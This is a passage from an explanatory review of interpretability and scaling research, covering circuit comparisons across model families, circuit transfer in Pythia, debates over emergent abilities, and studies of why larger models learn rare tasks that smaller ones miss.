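The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then patched in one head at a time from the original prompt. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference between "Yes" and "No". They also projected the residual stream onto its two main directions of variation to see where prompts with different answers first separated.

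| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third | Answers separate before the strongest head's layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 | no |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | no |
| Llama3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | yes |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | yes |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads seem to write the answer into the residual stream. In Llama and Gemma, the answer is already there when the strongest head acts, so that head probably amplifies it. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the computation is localized in Qwen and distributed in the other two.

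The patching scores support this for Gemma but not clearly for Llama, whose strongest head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's. The case for Llama therefore depends on where the answers separate, and two directions may miss a signal present in others. Still, Gemma shows that sharing keys and values doesn't always produce one dominant head. The difference between families could come from training, or from how many heads share each set of keys and values.

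Models that share keys and values between attention heads can still have similar heads in several layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies induction heads in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22 of Gemma-2 2B, which uses this design.

Multi-head latent attention, a related design introduced by DeepSeek, gives a different result. All the heads in a layer build their values and most of their keys from one compressed vector. Dhruvil S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model of this kind and found all five of its induction heads in layer 12 of 24. They suggest that the compressed vector makes it efficient for induction heads to share a layer. But they trained only one model, with no standard multi-head attention version for comparison, and the heads' induction scores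 were just 0.19 to 0.25.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Even if two models have differently shaped circuits, they could still be running the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) examined how much a circuit's shape reveals about its function, using five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The task was to copy a word. The prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, so the model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed set, keeping the copying rule the same throughout. They searched for a circuit three times per condition, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

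Pythia-160M did worse than random guessing on Venkatesh's induction task, which is harder because the prompts repeat only one word before the answer. The model copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time on other prompts, so its failure on this task doesn't show that it lacks induction heads.

Makou and colleagues defined a circuit by the connections between components, and measured the overlap of two circuits as the share of their combined connections that both contain. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for copying words from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, but even two searches with words from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Most of the difference between bands therefore comes from the search, which has to choose between interchangeable connections.

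The simplest test of whether the circuits were interchangeable took a circuit found with one band of words and measured its accuracy on the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 88% on a circuit's own band and 86% on the others.

A stricter version starts from the core, the connections found in all five conditions. It adds the connections specific to one band and measures how much accuracy improves on that band and on the others:

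transfer = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

A value near 1 means the added connections help everywhere, while a value near 0 means they help only with the words the search selected them for.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
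| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

Circuits in the larger models generally overlap less but transfer better. Anyone who looked only at the circuits' connections would conclude that larger models are more specialized.

The gains in this table need careful interpretation because they equal the entire gap in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. But Makou and colleagues report elsewhere that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore probably added every connection outside the core, including many that several bands share. Those shared connections would be expected to help other bands. The test of whole circuits doesn't have this problem.

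The researchers also ran a test that didn't depend on the circuits, in which they copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts used words from the same band.

One result fits less well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits' size, because those for rarer words contain more connections. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits again transferred well, but the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

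To check that the test does not always find circuits interchangeable, the researchers also trained small transformers with two known mechanisms. The first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 and transferred at −6%. The test can therefore detect different mechanisms when they are cleanly separated, but they may be less so in ordinary models.

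The data also show how design affects circuit size within one family. The numbers of connections kept are approximate.

| Pythia model | Layers × heads per layer | Possible connections | Kept in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 1,410 (12.3%) |
| 1B | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 910 (9.1%) |
| 410M | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 3,550 (4.4%) |
| 1.4B | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2,260 (2.8%) |

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, but the larger model has the smaller circuit. Pythia-1B also has a smaller circuit than Pythia-160M, although the two have a similar number of possible connections. Layers and heads seem to matter more than parameters. But the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each model, and moving a cutoff by one step changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three, so the decrease within each pair may not be real.

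How strictly researchers evaluate a circuit also matters more in larger models. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Keeping them all raised the core's accuracy by 22 points in the 70-million-parameter model and by 85 points in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly complete, especially in a larger model.

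### Criteria for a shared mechanism

Makou and colleagues compared circuits within one model at a time. Their transfer test can't be run directly between Pythia and Qwen2.5, because a connection in one model has no fixed counterpart in the other. Comparing models requires other criteria, such as the five that Trott proposes: what the components do, when they form, how deep they are, what they connect to, and which regions of the weights or activations they occupy. He studied heads in Pythia that attend to the previous token, and found that they matched better in when they formed than in where they formed.

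To measure attention to the previous token, he averaged

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_i A_h(i, i−1)

over the sentences of ten English stories. Here *n* is the number of tokens in a sentence, *i* runs from 2 to *n*, and A_h(i, i−1) is the attention that head *h* pays from one token to the token before it. He took the highest value in each model at 16 points during training and compared the resulting curves. Curves from two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves from different sizes 0.95. The match was closer when the models were larger.

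High correlations are easy to get when every curve starts low and rises once, so they show that the heads form at similar times but give little evidence of what the heads do. Trott treats function as the main criterion, and the others can strengthen the case or describe how the circuits differ.

The results on copying support this order. Circuits with different connections had the same function, so a difference in connections found in a single search is weak evidence of a different mechanism. Matching components aren't enough to show that two circuits share a mechanism, since Franco and colleagues found the same heads carrying different signals on different prompts.

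By these criteria, Qwen2.5's move to layer 0 is a difference in position. Venkatesh didn't examine what the layer 0 heads compute or which later heads depend on them, so it is unknown whether the larger models recall facts by a different algorithm.

Trott's models all use multi-head attention and the same training data, so they can't show whether changing the attention design would alter when or where these heads form. Venkatesh notes that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require otherwise identical models trained with and without it. Each version would also need several training runs, because chance alone can change where these heads form.

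## Why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones miss

Some mechanisms, such as Gemma-3's use of the newline to store a rhyme, appear only in the larger models of a single family, so attention design can't easily explain them. A smaller model may have too few parameters to represent such a mechanism, or it may have enough but never learn it from its training text. But sometimes the smaller model has made partial progress that the test doesn't detect. Researchers have argued about such cases since 2022.

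### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 scored near zero until 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model family, until 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but PaLM, a later Google model with the same general design, beat chance at 540 billion.

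In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. The table shows this probability for four invented models.

| Model | Each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
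|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| Second | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Third | 85% | 44% | 0.75 |
| Largest | 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The smallest model already gets half the tokens right, but a score that counts only perfect answers makes it look as if it can hardly do the task. A short test can hide even more ability, because a model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will probably score zero on 100 questions.

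Schaeffer and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-3 problems in multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the sudden jumps in performance between model sizes became gradual improvement. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for the exact answer, and the other gives credit only when the model's top choice is the right option.

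They concluded that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, but not that all of them are. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the smoother scores can show progress where there is none. One such score, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. If four options are correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second model scores much better, but neither uses the question to choose its answer.

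The same paper proposes defining emergence by a model's pretraining loss instead of its size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), it found that abilities appear once this loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold still appears when performance is measured with continuous scores. Dettmers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about outlier dimensions, which were more closely related to perplexity than to parameter count.

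Chance may also produce some jumps in performance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the same task could improve smoothly or suddenly with size, depending on the random seed used in training. At some sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had mastered the task and one that hadn't. The probability of each outcome changed gradually with size, and this was also true when they measured the loss. A researcher with only one run per size could therefore see a sharp threshold that would appear at a different size in a second set of runs.

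The dispute is mostly about outputs, so resolving it wouldn't establish whether a large model works differently inside. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls an ability mechanistically emergent only if the mechanism in large models is qualitatively different from the one in small models. Performance could improve smoothly as a new mechanism gradually takes over, or jump when an existing mechanism crosses a threshold. Sudden internal changes also occur in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures in small transformers.

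### Skills in order of how often text needs them

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain how a model's average loss can fall smoothly with size while particular abilities appear suddenly. They assume that knowledge comes in separate units, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a unit or not. Models learn the most useful units first, and the share of text that needs the *k*-th unit follows a power law:

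p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly the units become rarer, and ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. If each unit takes up the same number of parameters, a model with twice as many parameters learns twice as many units.

In an example where each skill needs 10 million parameters and α = 1, the most common skill is needed for 61% of tokens, the third most common for 6.8% and the twelfth for 0.42%.

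| Parameters | Skills learned | Third skill | Twelfth skill | Tokens that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 2 | no | no | 24% |
| 40M | 4 | yes | no | 13% |
| 80M | 8 | yes | no | 7.1% |
| 160M | 16 | yes | yes | 3.7% |

The last column falls by almost half with each doubling in model size, so the average loss shows no threshold. But anyone who tested only the twelfth skill would see it appear suddenly between 80 and 160 million parameters. That threshold also depends on the training text. If 5% of the training tokens required the twelfth skill, it would become the fourth most common, and the 40-million-parameter model would learn it.

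Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had to learn 500 small tasks. Each task was to say whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even, and some tasks came up far more often than others. Wider networks learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each task had a fairly sharp threshold in width, while the average loss across tasks fell smoothly as width increased.

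The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to almost any smooth curve.

Later theories keep parts of the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also derives subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) says that the quantization model is good at predicting how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

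The quantization model also assumes, without explaining why, that models learn skills in order of usefulness. Training adjusts all the parameters at once without ranking skills, so something else must keep a small model from learning a rare skill it has room for.

### When more training text isn't enough

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation of what that is. They begin by asking whether a small model just needs more text. A standard formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text is

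L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and α (a different quantity from Michaud's) is about 0.46 and β about 0.51. More text shrinks only the last term. A small model with unlimited text therefore still has the loss A/N^α, and a larger model with limited text can do better.

The exponents determine how much larger the model has to be. When a model is trained on the best amount of text for its computing budget, the last term is about 0.9 times the middle one. A smaller model trained on unlimited text can then match its loss only with at least about a quarter as many parameters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may break down with unlimited data. The formula also gives only the total loss, so it doesn't show which tasks the smaller model misses.

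Researchers trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. The input was a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task was to output a weighted copy of a separate part of the list. The network first had to compress the input into a smaller set of numbers, and the size of that set was the network's width. Each input number that a task needed counted as one feature. The tasks shared no features, but they competed for space in the compressed set.

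In this setup, the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to that task

Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%. In each task, the features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Feature | Utility |
|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.950 |
| Common task, second | 0.238 |
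| Common task, third | 0.106 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.059 |
| Rare task, first | 0.050 |
| Common task, fifth | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 uses all its space for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, although a single feature would capture most of the rare task. A network of width 5 learns that feature. The network of width 4 also learns it if the rare task makes up 8% of the examples instead of 5%, because the feature's utility then rises to 0.080 and it replaces the fourth feature of the common task.

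The trained networks closely followed this rule. Wider ones learned rarer tasks, including one that made up only 0.25% of the examples. When Huang and colleagues also varied how many features a task needed, utility still predicted what a network would learn, but frequency alone no longer did. Training six of the networks ten times longer, for a million steps, didn't help them with the tasks they had missed.

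### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

After each batch of examples, training uses the gradient to change the parameters in the direction that would most reduce the error on those examples. When a batch contains examples of a rare task, even a narrow network moves slightly toward solving it and begins to form a feature for it. The next batches may contain only common tasks. Their effect on the new feature depends on how much using the same parameters could still reduce the error on the common tasks.

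A narrow network doesn't have room for all the features that are useful for common tasks, so it can still improve a lot on them. The gradients from these tasks therefore stay strong, and after an update on a rare task they turn the parameters back toward the common ones. By the time the rare task comes up again, the network has lost most of what it learned about it and has to start over. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

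A wide network has room for nearly everything useful in the common tasks. Once it has learned that, those tasks produce little error and their gradients fade. The rare feature survives until the next rare examples arrive, which can then strengthen it. For their synthetic tasks, Huang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gradient *G* from the common tasks:

‖G‖ ≤ 2 · √(λ₁ · δ)

Here λ₁ is the highest utility of any common-task feature, and δ measures how much of the common tasks the network hasn't captured yet. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 lowers the limit by a factor of 10.

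The forgetting is easiest to see in a network with one neuron and two tasks. Let θ be the angle by which a rare example has turned the neuron away from the common task. If θ is small and each update has size η, then after *G* updates on the common task the remaining angle is about

θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G · θ₀

With η = 0.01, about 82% of the angle remains after 10 updates but only 13% after 100. Two neurons can specialize in one task each, so the rare task is no longer forgotten.

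If this is right, the timing of rare examples should matter even if their total number doesn't change. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones suffered far more. The narrow networks learned the task after each batch and forgot it before the next.

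### Rare tasks in OLMo's training text

Huang and colleagues then added two artificial tasks to the pretraining of OLMo models. They trained models with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. The smallest model received about 30,000 tokens per parameter, so a shortage of ordinary text is unlikely to explain its failures.

Both tasks use 100 random tokens, with hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label that shows whether the first has the lower value. In "address analyze pony", for example, the label "pony" means that "address" has the lower value. In modular addition, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The models saw half of the 10,000 possible pairs in training and had to work out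 the other half, so memorizing examples wasn't enough.

The number of examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Depending on that number, size made different kinds of difference:

| Task and frequency | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison, about 10 to 100 examples per batch | Models of all sizes improved along roughly the same curve relative to their loss on ordinary text |
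| Comparison, one example per batch | Smaller models left the curve one after another and leveled off at higher losses |
| Modular addition | Only larger models, and only at higher frequencies, went from memorizing examples to applying the rule |

How large OLMo must be to do comparisons depends on how often the task appears in its training data. With one example per batch, larger models did better even when compared at the same amount of training compute, so their advantage didn't come only from using more of it.

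For the comparison task, a single direction in the models' first layer encoded the order of the 100 tokens. Copying its value from one prompt to another changed the answer as expected 96% of the time. This direction was easier to recover from larger models, and from models that had seen the task more often. For modular addition, larger models contained more of the wave-like features that other networks use for this kind of arithmetic.

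Timing mattered here too. Supplying 100 comparison examples every 100 batches led to a higher loss on the task than supplying one in every batch, although the total number of examples was the same.

To look for interference directly, Huang and colleagues took the gradient on the neurons most involved in comparison and measured its cosine similarity with the direction that would most improve the task (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The gradient from ordinary text had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter one. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task much less in the larger model.

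The similarity measurements are the weakest part of the evidence. A positive similarity means that ordinary text, on average, pushed the small model slightly toward solving the task, which is not what we would expect if ordinary text were overwriting what the model had learned about it. The large variation between batches fits the overwriting explanation better than the average does. Larger models also have more parameters per neuron, and the similarity between vectors with more dimensions tends to be closer to zero by chance alone. The timing experiment is more convincing because it varies only when the model sees the examples.

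### What a model can express and what it learns

Huang and colleagues emphasize that every network in the synthetic experiments, however small, could have learned any one of the tasks by itself. A small network missed the rare tasks because, with that mixture of examples, other uses of its limited space reduced the training loss more. In this account, capacity still matters because all the tasks share it. A network of width 4 can hold the rare feature in the example above, but not together with the four most useful features of the common task.

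The smaller OLMo models kept up with the larger ones on comparison when it appeared often enough in training, so they don't seem to have had any basic difficulty representing it. They didn't learn the rule for modular addition even when it appeared more often, so those runs alone can't show that they could have represented it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. In a small model, though, the new feature may displace something else. The same reasoning would explain why a small model can often learn a missing task from further training focused on it, when there is less competition from ordinary text.

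### Mechanisms reported only in large models

If this account is right, a mechanism should appear in smaller models when predicting the training text requires it more often. This happened when Li and Webb trained small networks only on abstract rules, and the networks formed symbol abstraction heads. The account also fits Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that planning for couplets appears only in larger models because couplets are rare.

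If this account is right, small models that seem to lack a mechanism may form traces of it after each relevant batch and lose them soon afterward. Researchers would probably miss these traces in Pythia, whose saved snapshots are mostly about 1,000 training steps apart. It would also mean that spreading the same examples more evenly over training should help small models more than large ones. Developers could test this without adding data.

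Other thresholds may have different causes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* points out that a task with many consecutive steps may require a model with at least as many layers. Huang and colleagues mainly made their models wider and used 16 layers in all but the smallest, so their results provide little evidence about mechanisms that depend on depth. Interference between tasks doesn't obviously explain outlier dimensions either, since these depend heavily on the optimizer and other training settings.

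The added tasks also differ from natural abilities in that they consist of three tokens at the start of a text and are unrelated to what follows. Natural tasks often share components, as Merullo and colleagues found for indirect objects and colored objects. A model could therefore learn a rare natural task with less practice, because it has already learned most of the steps from common tasks. The synthetic networks have no such sharing. They also store at most one feature per unit of width, whereas real models seem to store more through superposition. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* mentions a rival explanation from MIT that links the benefits of size to superposition.

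Some of the gap between the OLMo models could come from the training settings. All five started from the same learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, but small models often do better with a higher one. Zhao and colleagues' result is also a reason to repeat the runs near each threshold with several random seeds. Huang and colleagues call their results supporting evidence and say that limits on what models can express and differences in how efficiently they learn from data probably contribute too. They didn't test models above 4 billion parameters.

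The account is hard to apply to natural abilities, mainly because nobody knows how often most of them come up in training. Huang and colleagues estimated a minimum frequency for two familiar tasks by counting phrases such as "it has increased from 20 to", but the same task can appear in many other forms. Counting how often planning a word or applying an abstract rule would help predict ordinary text is even harder. Without such counts, researchers could explain almost any ability that appears late by calling it rare after the fact. A fairer test would be to add a known number of natural examples, such as couplets, to the training data of models of several sizes.
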